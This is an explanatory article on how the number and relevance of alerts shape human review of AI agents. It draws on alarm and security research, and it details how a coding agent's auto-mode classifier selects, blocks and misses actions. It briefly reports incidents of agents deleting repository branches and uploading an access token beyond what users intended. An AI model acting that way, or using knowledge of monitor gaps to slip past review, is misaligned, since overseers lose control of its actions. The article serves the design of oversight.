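# How the number and relevance of alerts affect human oversight of AI systems

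## What reviewers of AI systems see, and how alerts are counted

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system, check its work, and can step in to stop or overrule it. Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents. An agent is a program built around a large language model that plans a step, carries it out with a tool (such as a command line, a web browser or a company database), takes in the result and plans the next step. Because agents act on real files and accounts, the organisations that run them usually want a person to be able to block their actions.

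A person reviewing an AI system rarely watches everything it does. A monitor (often a second AI model that reads what the first one does) or a fixed permission rule selects some items, called *alerts*, for the person to decide on. Two numbers describe the alerts a reviewer receives: how many arrive, and what share of them deserve any action. Psychologists and engineers studied both in control rooms, hospitals and network security long before AI agents existed, and people who design oversight for agents borrow heavily from that work.

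### Three kinds of review

Some reviewers approve an agent's actions before they run. The software that turns a model's output into actions can contain approval checkpoints, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person allows or denies the proposed action. The alert the person sees is called an *approval prompt*. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, shows one in its manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file.

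Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log of actions a reviewer would want to catch. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents went further than the user had intended but showed no sign of hostile purpose, so a reviewer who looks only for commands that seem malicious will miss such actions. The reviewer also has to consider what the user asked for earlier, because that determines whether a command that deletes branches is routine or harmful.

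The reviewer is usually also the person who gave the agent its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats this double role as a difficulty in itself, because the same person has to pursue a goal and judge whether each step towards it is safe. Approval prompts also arrive in the middle of other work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions each day, and users approve 97% of the prompts.

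Other reviewers read flags on the logs of finished work, where a monitor has marked passages or whole sessions as suspect. No work is held up until the reviewer answers, so a backlog can build up without anyone noticing. By the time somebody reads a flag, the harm may already be done, and the reviewer can only find out what happened and repair it. In one analysis of sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, Anthropic used a model to grade each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A human reviewer of flagged logs has to judge the same two things.

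Network security teams have the longest experience with such queues. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts sort incoming alerts and more senior analysts investigate the ones passed on to them.

A third group reviews code that an agent submits. The agent works alone, perhaps overnight, and then submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that somebody must accept before they enter the codebase. Anthropic reports that teams at Adobe and Nuro already work this way. Reviewers make fewer decisions than they would with approval prompts, but each decision covers much more. If every pull request goes to a reviewer, it is an alert only in a loose sense, because no monitor has selected it. The reviewer instead selects which lines to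 read within it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they had trouble reviewing code written by agents. Some had begun to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so test results in effect determined which code they examined. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were regular users of agents, so the interviews describe keen adopters and don't show how common these habits are. The developers also began their oversight before any alert appeared, by restricting what the agent could do and working out plans with it. A developer's permission rules partly determine how many prompts appear later.

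### Why selection is unavoidable

A person could in principle read everything an agent does, and some people do for short sessions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Mitchell and colleagues note that the record also includes the model's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it passed to them and its exchanges with other components, all produced faster than a user can meaningfully review. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents work together, the oversight process may saturate before humans can intervene.

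*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) estimates the false alerts from a detector on one large network, using a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million data packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would produce some 443,000 false alerts an hour. If an analyst can work through 12 alerts an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift for that one tool. A detector that sounds precise can therefore still be useless, and having a monitor select items for review does not by itself reduce them to a number that people can read.

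Selection tends to happen in layers. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check, is a fairly typical design that Anthropic describes in detail. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass without a check. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because version control can undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first stage flagged.

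When this classifier blocks an action, it returns the action to the agent, which usually finds another approach. The person is notified only if the agent stops to ask or if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Most of what the classifier flags is therefore not an alert in the sense used here, because no person has to make a decision.

### The basic quantities

Suppose a monitor reads $N$ items in a day. The *base rate* $b$ is the share of those items that are real problems, before the monitor has selected among them. The *hit rate* $h$ is the share of the real problems that the monitor flags. The *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the share of the harmless items that it flags. The queue then holds $Nbh$ true alerts and $N(1-b)f$ false ones, and the total is

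$$V = N\,[\,bh + (1-b)f\,]$$

The share of alerts that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

*Alert volume* is the number of alerts that one reviewer receives in a stated period. If four people split the queue evenly, each has a volume of $V/4$, and the share of true alerts doesn't change. *Alert relevance* is the share of alerts that deserve action. It equals the positive predictive value if the alerts that deserve action are exactly the true detections. In practice, the two can differ because some true detections are redundant. The tenth report of the same break-in, for example, is a true detection but gives the analyst nothing new to do. Erbacher quotes an industry survey in which 52% of alerts were false and 64% were redundant.

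### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 agent actions a day, of which 20 are harmful (a base rate of 0.2%). It gives each action a suspicion score and raises an alert for every action that scores above a threshold. A lenient threshold gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while a strict one gives 70% and 0.2%. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic.

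| | Person reads everything | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions shown | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Harmless actions shown | 9,980 | about 200 | about 20 |
| Items to review | 10,000 | about 218 | about 34 |
| Share that are harmful | 0.2% | 8% | 41% |
| Harmful actions never shown | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Even the lenient monitor finds far more harmful actions than random sampling would. Of the 218 actions it flags, 18 are harmful, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain less than 0.5 harmful actions on average.

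Raising the threshold then changes volume and relevance together. There is one dial, and turning it cuts the queue to less than a sixth of its size while relevance rises fivefold. This happens because the false-alarm rate falls by a factor of ten and the hit rate by less than a quarter. At the pace of 12 alerts an hour that Erbacher uses, the lenient queue is 18 hours of work and the strict one just under three. (Erbacher's pace is for security investigations. A developer can dismiss an approval prompt in seconds.)

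The strict setting leaves six harmful actions unflagged, four more than the looser setting, and no reviewer sees them. To the reviewer, the strict queue looks better because it is shorter and more worthwhile. The missed actions would be found only if someone went back through the unflagged ones. Which threshold stops more harm depends on how well people handle 218 alerts compared with 34, which cannot be determined from the formulas.

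The example also shows why it matters to define each rate. Erbacher collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from published work on intrusion detection and found several that conflict. In different papers, the term means the share of harmless items flagged, the share of alerts that are false, the share of attacks missed, or the average of the first and third. For the lenient monitor, these come to 2%, 92%, 10% and 6%. He also found conflicting definitions of "detection rate", and at least one review that compared figures from different papers as though they measured the same thing.

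### Sensitivity and response criterion

A stricter threshold does not make the monitor any better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such judgements, keeps two properties apart. *Sensitivity* is how well a person or monitor tells problems from harmless items. The *response criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it says "problem". If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless items follow two bell curves of equal width, both can be computed from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

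$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h) + z(f)\,]$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity, $c$ is the criterion, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre. The lenient setting gives $d' \approx 3.3$ and $c \approx 0.4$, and the strict one gives $d' \approx 3.4$ and $c \approx 1.2$. Sensitivity is nearly the same in both, so the example describes one monitor that requires more evidence for an alert at the strict setting.

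Real systems often change both at once. In Anthropic's tests of its classifier, the fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. False alarms fell and misses rose, as in the table, but by the formula above $d'$ also rose, from about 2.9 to about 3.6. This suggests that besides raising the threshold for flagging an action, the second stage's extra reasoning better separated harmless actions from dangerous ones.

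The estimate is rough. The false alarms came from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and the misses came from a separate set of only 52 dangerous actions. The second set contains only actions that an employee denied or someone later flagged, so it excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Like the monitor, a human reviewer has a sensitivity and a criterion. A harmful action gets through if the monitor doesn't flag it or the reviewer approves it. The reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of real problems shown to them that they stop. It needs to be measured directly, because it can't be reliably inferred from the share of alerts the reviewer approves. In the lenient queue, a flawless reviewer would still approve 92% of the alerts, and a careless reviewer might approve the same share.

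### Why an accurate monitor still produces mostly false alerts

The 8% in the table is low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to one. The monitor catches nine problems in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless action in fifty, but there are so many harmless actions that false alerts still far outnumber correct ones.

Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which introduces it with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, and so do about 10,000 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to answer 99% because they ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate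 fallacy.

He then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions. If the detector catches both and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it raises a hundred false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to about 58% at the lower false-alarm rate. When problems are rare, then, a designer who wants a more relevant queue has to work mainly on reducing false alarms.

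The number of alerts also depends on what counts as one item. If every record in Axelsson's installation had raised a separate alarm at the same rates, the security officer would have faced ten times as many alarms, and 2% of them would still have been relevant. Grouping related records is one of the few changes that affect the number of alerts without affecting the share that are relevant.

Axelsson also believed that if most alarms were false, the officer would learn to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. This was a conjecture based on studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants, because he said no experiments existed for intrusion detection. It treats the relevance of alarms as a separate problem from their volume.

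Modern figures can be worse than his. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Strictly, this is a relevance figure, since it counts only what the detectors had already flagged, though they present it as a low base rate.

The same pressure would make a reviewer's queue seem worse as an AI agent becomes safer. If the lenient monitor is unchanged and harmful actions fall from 20 a day to 2, the queue shrinks only from 218 alerts to about 202, while relevance falls from 8% to under 1%.

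By contrast, the actions that the lenient monitor leaves unflagged are almost always harmless. Of roughly 9,782 such actions, two are harmful, or about one in 5,000. That rate is reassuring about any single action, but less so about the whole day if one of the two harmful actions wiped a database.

### "Alert fatigue" describes an outcome

When reviewers stop responding well to alerts, people who work with alerts call it *alert fatigue*, or *approval fatigue* when the alerts are prompts from agents. Researchers mostly define it by results rather than by how tired reviewers are. Ndichu and colleagues use three measures: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Alert fatigue is present when any of the three exceeds what the site can tolerate. By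 this definition, a team that isn't tired still has alert fatigue if it receives twice as many alerts as it has time to review.

Several different things could produce such results. The simplest is *overload*, where reviewers don't have time for all the alerts, so they glance at some and skip others. In the *cry-wolf effect*, people respond more slowly or less often to alerts after many false ones. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can occur even when the earlier alerts were true. In the *vigilance decrement*, people detect less the longer they monitor. In the *prevalence effect*, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Automation bias*, which Mitchell and colleagues stress for agents, is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong.

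These causes call for different remedies. Rest breaks might help with a vigilance decrement but would do little for a reviewer who has learned, correctly, that 92 alerts in 100 are false. Changing the threshold cannot show which cause is responsible, because it changes several things at once. When a team moves from the lenient setting to the strict one, its reviewers have fewer alerts, fewer false alerts, less repetition, less time at the screen and a higher proportion of real problems. If they then catch a larger share of the harmful actions they see, almost every explanation on the list would have predicted the improvement.

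## How the share of true alerts affects whether people respond

The main argument for giving reviewers a more relevant queue is the cry-wolf effect, in which many false alerts make people slower or less likely to respond to later ones. The effect is real, but its size varies a great deal between experiments. When nine in ten alerts are false, people in some experiments ignore most of them, while people in others still examine them one by one. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people can check that an alert is true before responding, and on how much other work they have.

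### When an alert deserves action

An alert can be true and still need no action. A scanner may correctly report that a server runs an old version of Java with a known security hole. If the company already knows this and keeps the old version because another program needs it, nobody has to do anything. Security analysts call such an alert a *benign trigger*, to distinguish it from a false alarm. It improves the scanner's measured accuracy but lowers the share of alerts in the queue that need action.

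A repeated alert about a known problem usually needs no action. But if it arrives after the problem was thought to be fixed, it does need action, because it shows that the fix failed. Two identical alerts can therefore differ in relevance, depending on what happened between them.

Some false alerts are useful. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for opening a file of passwords, but the agent had permission. The developer may decide that the agent shouldn't have had permission and change the rule. It makes sense to count that alert as relevant because it led to a change. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, goes further and suggests, partly from his own experience, that false alerts help analysts by repeatedly showing them what normal activity looks like, so that abnormal activity stands out. Even if he is right, counting that learning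 as relevance would make every alert relevant and the measure useless.

Alerts that a reviewer rightly overrides are the hardest to classify. For example, a prescribing system warns that a patient is allergic to a drug, but the doctor prescribes it anyway because the patient has taken it before without a reaction. If the patient's record already contained that fact, the software could have suppressed the warning, and it is fair to call the alert irrelevant. If only the doctor knew, the alert needed a person's judgement even though the prescription stayed the same, and a count of only the alerts that changed something would leave it out.

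Most of the experiments below avoid these difficulties because each alert is either true or false, and every true alert calls for the same response. In those experiments, relevance equals the positive predictive value.

### Why an override rate does not measure inattention

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Where pharmacists or doctors later checked the overrides against patient records and guidelines, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

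One of those studies, of outpatient care, shows that the override rate alone is a poor guide to whether doctors respond appropriately to warnings. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function, but the assessors judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. That comes to about 60 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 allergy warnings and nearly 690 per 1,000 kidney warnings.

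A doctor can override an alert and still act on its warning. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor". If a doctor prescribes the drug but orders extra blood tests because of the alert, the log still records an override.

An appropriate override doesn't prove that the doctor read the warning, because a doctor who dismisses every alert will be right whenever one is irrelevant. Approval rates have the same problem, since a careful developer and a careless one may approve the same share of prompts. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which alerts were true and compare how often people override true and false ones.

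### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting when an alert appears, and *reliance* means refraining from action when none appears. A developer who stops to inspect a command because of a prompt is complying. One who leaves the agent alone as long as no prompt appears is relying on the monitor. (Clicking "allow" without reading is not compliance, although the developer has technically answered the prompt.)

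In 2004 Joachim Meyer, an engineering researcher, argued that compliance and reliance should depend on different errors. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alert weaker evidence of a problem, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence weaker evidence of safety. The negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged items that are harmless, measures how well silence indicates safety. In the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions, only 8% of the lenient monitor's alerts were true, but 99.98% of the actions it left unflagged were harmless. On Meyer's account, a reviewer could sensibly doubt this monitor's alerts and still assume that an unflagged action is harmless.

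Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, got results that fit this account. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the simple on-off version of the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the other, it missed only 4 but gave 16 false alarms. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less and kept the cursor on target better. They may have tracked better because the alert missed fewer conflicts, so they spent less time watching for aircraft themselves.

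Other experiments found that false alarms also reduce reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. Before each grid, a signal indicated whether a 3 was present (red) or absent (green). The experimenters compared people's response criterion, or how readily they reported a 3, with and without these signals. They defined compliance as being more ready to report a 3 after red, and reliance as being less ready to after green.

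For some participants, the green signal was right 90% of the time, while the red signal was right either 75% or 95% of the time. They relied on green when red was right 95% of the time. When red was right only 75% of the time, green had no detectable effect on their judgement, although it was still right 90% of the time. For the other participants, making green less accurate didn't reduce compliance with red. False alarms, unlike misses, therefore affected both compliance with red and reliance on green.

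Participants may have feared missing a target more than reporting one that wasn't there, and so stopped trusting the absence of an alarm once they had any reason to doubt the system. Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but that seems unlikely here because participants learned after every grid whether they had been right. The green signal stayed at 90% accuracy, so a less accurate red signal made the whole system less accurate, and participants may have reacted to the system's overall performance rather than to false alarms specifically.

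### All, none or in proportion

Suppose a reviewer can't tell true alerts from false ones, and knows only that a share $p$ of them is true. Ignoring a true alert costs $C_M$, and acting on a false one costs $C_F$. The average cost of ignoring an alert is then $pC_M$, and the average cost of acting on it is $(1-p)C_F$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The reviewer has the same information about every alert, so the best policy is to respond to all of them or to none. Responding to all of them is better when the share of true alerts is above a cut-off. The cut-off is 50% if missing a problem and responding needlessly are equally bad, and 1% if missing a problem is 99 times as bad. In the lenient queue, about 18 of 218 alerts are true, so responding to all of them is better if missing a problem is more than about 11 times as bad as responding needlessly.

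Many people use *probability matching*, responding to roughly the share of alerts that they expect to be true. This is less accurate than answering every alert when most are true and none when most are false. For example, if 70% of alerts are true, someone who answers every alert is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$).

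The best-known evidence for probability matching is a 1995 paper by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same work, reports an experiment with 138 students. The students worked on other tasks while alarms of low, medium or high urgency went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to every alarm or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

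Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, studied how quickly people respond to warnings. People mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but clearly shifted to responding slowly at 25%, according to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. This looks more like a threshold than a gradual decline, although it is hard to say where the threshold lies with so few levels.

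### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range. Across four experiments, 256 students played the operator of a chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. A red light meant a container was probably faulty, and a green light meant it was probably fine. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass.

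In every group, the alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The share of containers that were faulty ranged from 5% to 81% across the groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for either kind of mistake. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order of supplies, and their points affected their pay.

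In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each mistake, and the experimenters then told them the alarm's actual record. By the second half of the session, participants answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and almost all when 70% or 90% were true. The response rate rose sharply between the groups with 50% and 70% true alarms.

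On average this looks like probability matching, at least in the three groups where no more than half of the alarms were true. But individuals in those groups followed at least two quite different policies. Of the 35 people, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Even the people with a mixed policy mostly answered more often than matching would predict. For instance, they answered 66% of the alarms in the group where half were true.

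A much larger share of participants ignored nearly every alarm than in Bliss's study. One possible reason is that they knew exactly how reliable the alarm was, which made the best policy easier to work out.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed what appears to be the same group of 56 people, so their results are not independent evidence. They asked participants how many of the alarms they thought were true and how much they trusted the alarms. Participants who thought more of the alarms were true responded more often (a correlation of 0.65), and trust did not explain this link. Trust was lowest when half of the alarms were true and somewhat higher when only 10% were, perhaps because participants took "trust" to mean that the alarm was predictable. People can apparently stop responding to alarms because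 they think an alarm is unlikely to be true, without losing trust in the system.

The other three experiments let participants check. They could open a menu, select the container and look at its heat distribution, which showed with certainty whether the alarm was true. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. One experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds by adding a second measurement. Another kept the shorter check but gave participants an extra task, exchanging coolant between tanks. The most common responses to an alarm were these:

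| True alarms | No check possible (56 people) | 8-second check (80 people) | 14-second check (60 people) | 8-second check, extra task (60 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore, or answer some | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Ignore, or answer some | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Answer | Check | Check | Answer |
| 90% | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

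With the eight-second check, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the two groups with the fewest true alarms, only two of 32 people ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the session, and nobody ignored 90%. Nearly doubling the time a check took made people check slightly less, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

The extra task had a larger effect. With it, participants ignored most alarms when 10% were true, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. They still checked alarms when 30% were true, and mostly responded without checking when 70% were. The cry-wolf effect therefore returned only at the lowest share of true alarms. An experiment that varied this share but not workload would not have shown that the effect depended on both.

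### Why people checked so many false alarms

The researchers had expected people to check most when an alarm was equally likely to be true or false. If a check costs $k$ and always gives the right answer, it is the best choice when

$$k < \min\,[\,pC_M,\;(1-p)C_F\,]$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is largest at $p = 0.5$ and equally small at 0.1 and 0.9. People should therefore check about as often when 10% of alarms are true as when 90% are.

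When 90% of alarms were true, participants often accepted them without checking. When only 10% were true, they checked almost every time, even though ignoring an alarm then carried the same risk of a mistake as accepting one at 90%. They seem to have been much more willing to rework a good container than to let a faulty one through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have made misses feel more serious than the scoring implied, or that people generally find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

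Under the experiment's scoring, this caution probably lost participants more points than it saved. A wrong decision left a participant four points worse off than a right one, so ignoring an alarm with a 10% chance of being true lost 0.4 points on average. In the first experiment, people in the three groups with the fewest true alarms completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute session, or roughly one every ten seconds. At that rate, eight seconds of checking would lose a little over one point. This is a rough estimate, because people may have checked alarms when they had nothing else to do. When checking became possible, orders in those groups fell to about 60.

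Participants judged 98% of alarms correctly when 10% of the alarms were true, but only 82% when 70% were true. They made better decisions when fewer alarms were true because they were less willing to trust an alarm without checking it. But the false alarms also displaced other work, which these accuracy figures don't measure.

The responses to green lights also test Meyer's claim about reliance. When checking was impossible, people in the three groups with the lowest shares of true alarms (10%, 30% and 50%) left nearly every green light alone. Unlike in the experiment with the blurred digits, false alarms did not reduce reliance. Misses did reduce it once people could check. As the share of green lights that were wrong rose from 2% to 7%, the share of green lights that people checked rose from almost none to about 40%. But the groups with fewer false alarms also had more misses, so the experiments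 can't cleanly separate their effects. Overall, the evidence clearly shows that misses weaken reliance and false alarms weaken compliance, and false alarms sometimes weaken reliance too.

All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students could answer an alarm with a couple of clicks. Responding to a real alarm often takes far more work, which might make people less willing to answer even quite reliable alarms. The check also removed all doubt about whether an alarm was true, so the experiments don't show how people would behave if it removed only some.

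### Is it rational to ignore mostly false alerts?

In the first plant experiment, when fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring all of them was a better choice than answering some. Ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one carried the same penalty, people had no way to tell true alarms from false ones, and ignoring alarms left more time for paid work.

The conclusion depends on those conditions, and oversight rarely meets them. For example, a missed problem usually does much more harm than a needless response. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators in dangerous settings be firmly ordered to answer every alarm, however often it is false. They point out that airlines already do this with the cockpit system that warns of an imminent collision. Where most alarms are true and nobody can check them, they suggest automating the response, because people would answer nearly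 every alarm anyway.

Reviewers lose time on every false alert, while the company or its customers may bear most of the damage when a reviewer misses a true one. Ignoring the queue can then be reasonable for the reviewer even when it is bad for everyone else, and telling reviewers to be more careful doesn't change their incentives.

A reviewer who ignores every alert also has no way of noticing when the share of true alerts rises, which will happen if the monitor improves or an agent starts to misbehave more often. The reviewer will go on ignoring alerts, even if that was only reasonable when fewer of them were true.

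A person who reviews an AI agent's actions can usually tell some alerts apart, because an approval prompt shows the command and the developer knows what the task was. If 8% of prompts are for harmful actions, reading one is worthwhile as long as the time it takes is worth less than 8% of the damage from a harmful action. This assumes that reading shows whether the action is harmful and that the developer would otherwise approve it. A few seconds of reading is easily worthwhile if the command might delete a database, but may not be if the worst outcome is a badly named file. The argument for ignoring all alerts is therefore much weaker for approval prompts than for warning lights, unless the prompts are so hard to understand that the developer learns nothing from reading them.

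### Security analysts who judged every alert

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) studied a task closer to that kind of review. Participants classified simulated security alerts as true or false, using information that helped to distinguish them. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 86% were.

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to the same account from two cities in less time than the journey would take. This may mean a stolen password, but it can also happen when a traveller's phone connects through its home network. Each alert listed the cities, the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the time between logins. A written guide gave typical travel times and explained common innocent causes. After five training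 examples, participants marked each of 50 alerts "escalate" or "don't escalate".

Fifty-one people with varying experience of security took part. The 25 in one group saw 25 true and 25 false alerts, and the 26 in the other saw seven true and 43 false. (Roden's thesis on the same experiment gives 96% as the higher false-alarm rate. Seven true alerts out of 50 make it 86%, as in both later papers, so the thesis figure is probably a slip.)

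Roden found no sign that a high share of false alerts made people miss the true ones. Participants escalated about 90% of the true alerts when half of all alerts were false, and nearly all of them when most alerts were false. This difference is weak evidence that false alerts improve detection, because each person in the mostly-false group saw only seven true alerts, so a single miss would have lowered their score by 14 percentage points. Both groups correctly dismissed about the same share of false alerts.

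The groups did differ in speed and precision, meaning the share of escalated alerts that were true. The group with fewer false alerts was 39% faster, and its precision was about 60% higher. The mix of alerts could produce this difference in precision without any change in how people judged them. Suppose everyone escalates 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. If they see 25 true and 25 false alerts, about 75% of the alerts they escalate are true. If they see seven true and 43 false, only about 33% are. This is the base-rate effect again, at the reviewer's stage instead of the monitor's. The lower precision matters to whoever receives the escalated cases, but it doesn't show that the reviewers became less attentive.

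The difference in speed is harder to explain. False alerts may have taken longer to judge because a reviewer has to rule out a break-in before dismissing them.

The cry-wolf effect was unlikely to appear in this experiment because participants had to classify every alert and so couldn't ignore any. They had no other task and no time limit, and the median session took under 16 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert. These conditions resembled those in the plant experiments where people could check alerts and weren't too busy, and the results were similar. People caught most of the true alerts even when few alerts were true, but they lost time on the false ones.

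### Air traffic controllers

Laboratory results might not carry over to professionals who answer the same kind of alert for years. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in records of real air traffic, where software alerts controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. They examined aircraft movements around 495 of these alerts to work out which were true and what the controllers did.

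About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. The controllers seem mostly to have left unanswered the alerts that needed no action, although the response rate alone would have suggested a cry-wolf effect.

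The most likely explanation is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the aircraft on a display all the time, so they can judge for themselves whether two of them are in conflict, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Access to this kind of information made the cry-wolf effect almost vanish in the plant experiments, and controllers have it without stopping other work to open a menu. A missed conflict could also kill hundreds of people, so even a small chance that an alert is true is enough for controllers to take it seriously.

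Unlike the controller, a reviewer who opens a flagged log the next morning has not been following the agent's work and must reconstruct it from the log. A developer working alongside the agent is more like the controller, at least while there is only one agent to follow.

The study is also limited evidence that false alerts do no harm. The centres differed in traffic and staff as well as in their share of false alerts, and the researchers couldn't assign controllers to centres. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true. Getty and colleagues saw slow responses only when 25% of alerts were true, and the students in the plant who could check their alarms ignored most of them only when 10% were true. The controllers' share of true alerts may never have been low enough to make them respond slowly or ignore alerts.

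## How the number of alerts affects attention

A long queue of alerts can weaken oversight even if most of them are true. The reviewer may run out of time, lose track of other work, or stop noticing a message after seeing it many times. The evidence for these effects is uneven. In laboratory experiments, people pay much less attention to a warning as early as the second time they see it. In clinics, doctors accept a smaller share of reminders when they get more of them per visit, but they don't seem to tire of a particular reminder as the months pass. Some comparisons between hospitals found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override.

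### Overload, interruption and habituation

*Overload* is a shortage of time. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for the lenient queue of 218 alerts in the earlier example. At 12 alerts an hour, the reviewer gets through 96. If the 18 harmful actions sit at random positions in the queue, the reviewer properly examines only about eight of them. This can happen even if the reviewer is neither bored nor distrustful. Performance should recover as soon as the queue shrinks or a second reviewer joins, but a new colour or layout shouldn't help.

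How much an alert interrupts someone depends on what they are doing when it arrives. Someone in the middle of a task has to put it aside, judge the alert and then remember where they were. Alerts that arrive together also compete for attention, so ten in a minute should be more disruptive than ten spread over a day. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, an extra task made people ignore most alarms when 10% were true.

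*Habituation* builds up with repetition, even when the person has plenty of time. A habituated response should partly recover after a period without the alert and return when the alert looks different. Habituation can also spread to similar stimuli. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings* that this may make people who see frequent software notifications respond less to rare security warnings.

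| | Overload | Interruption | Habituation |
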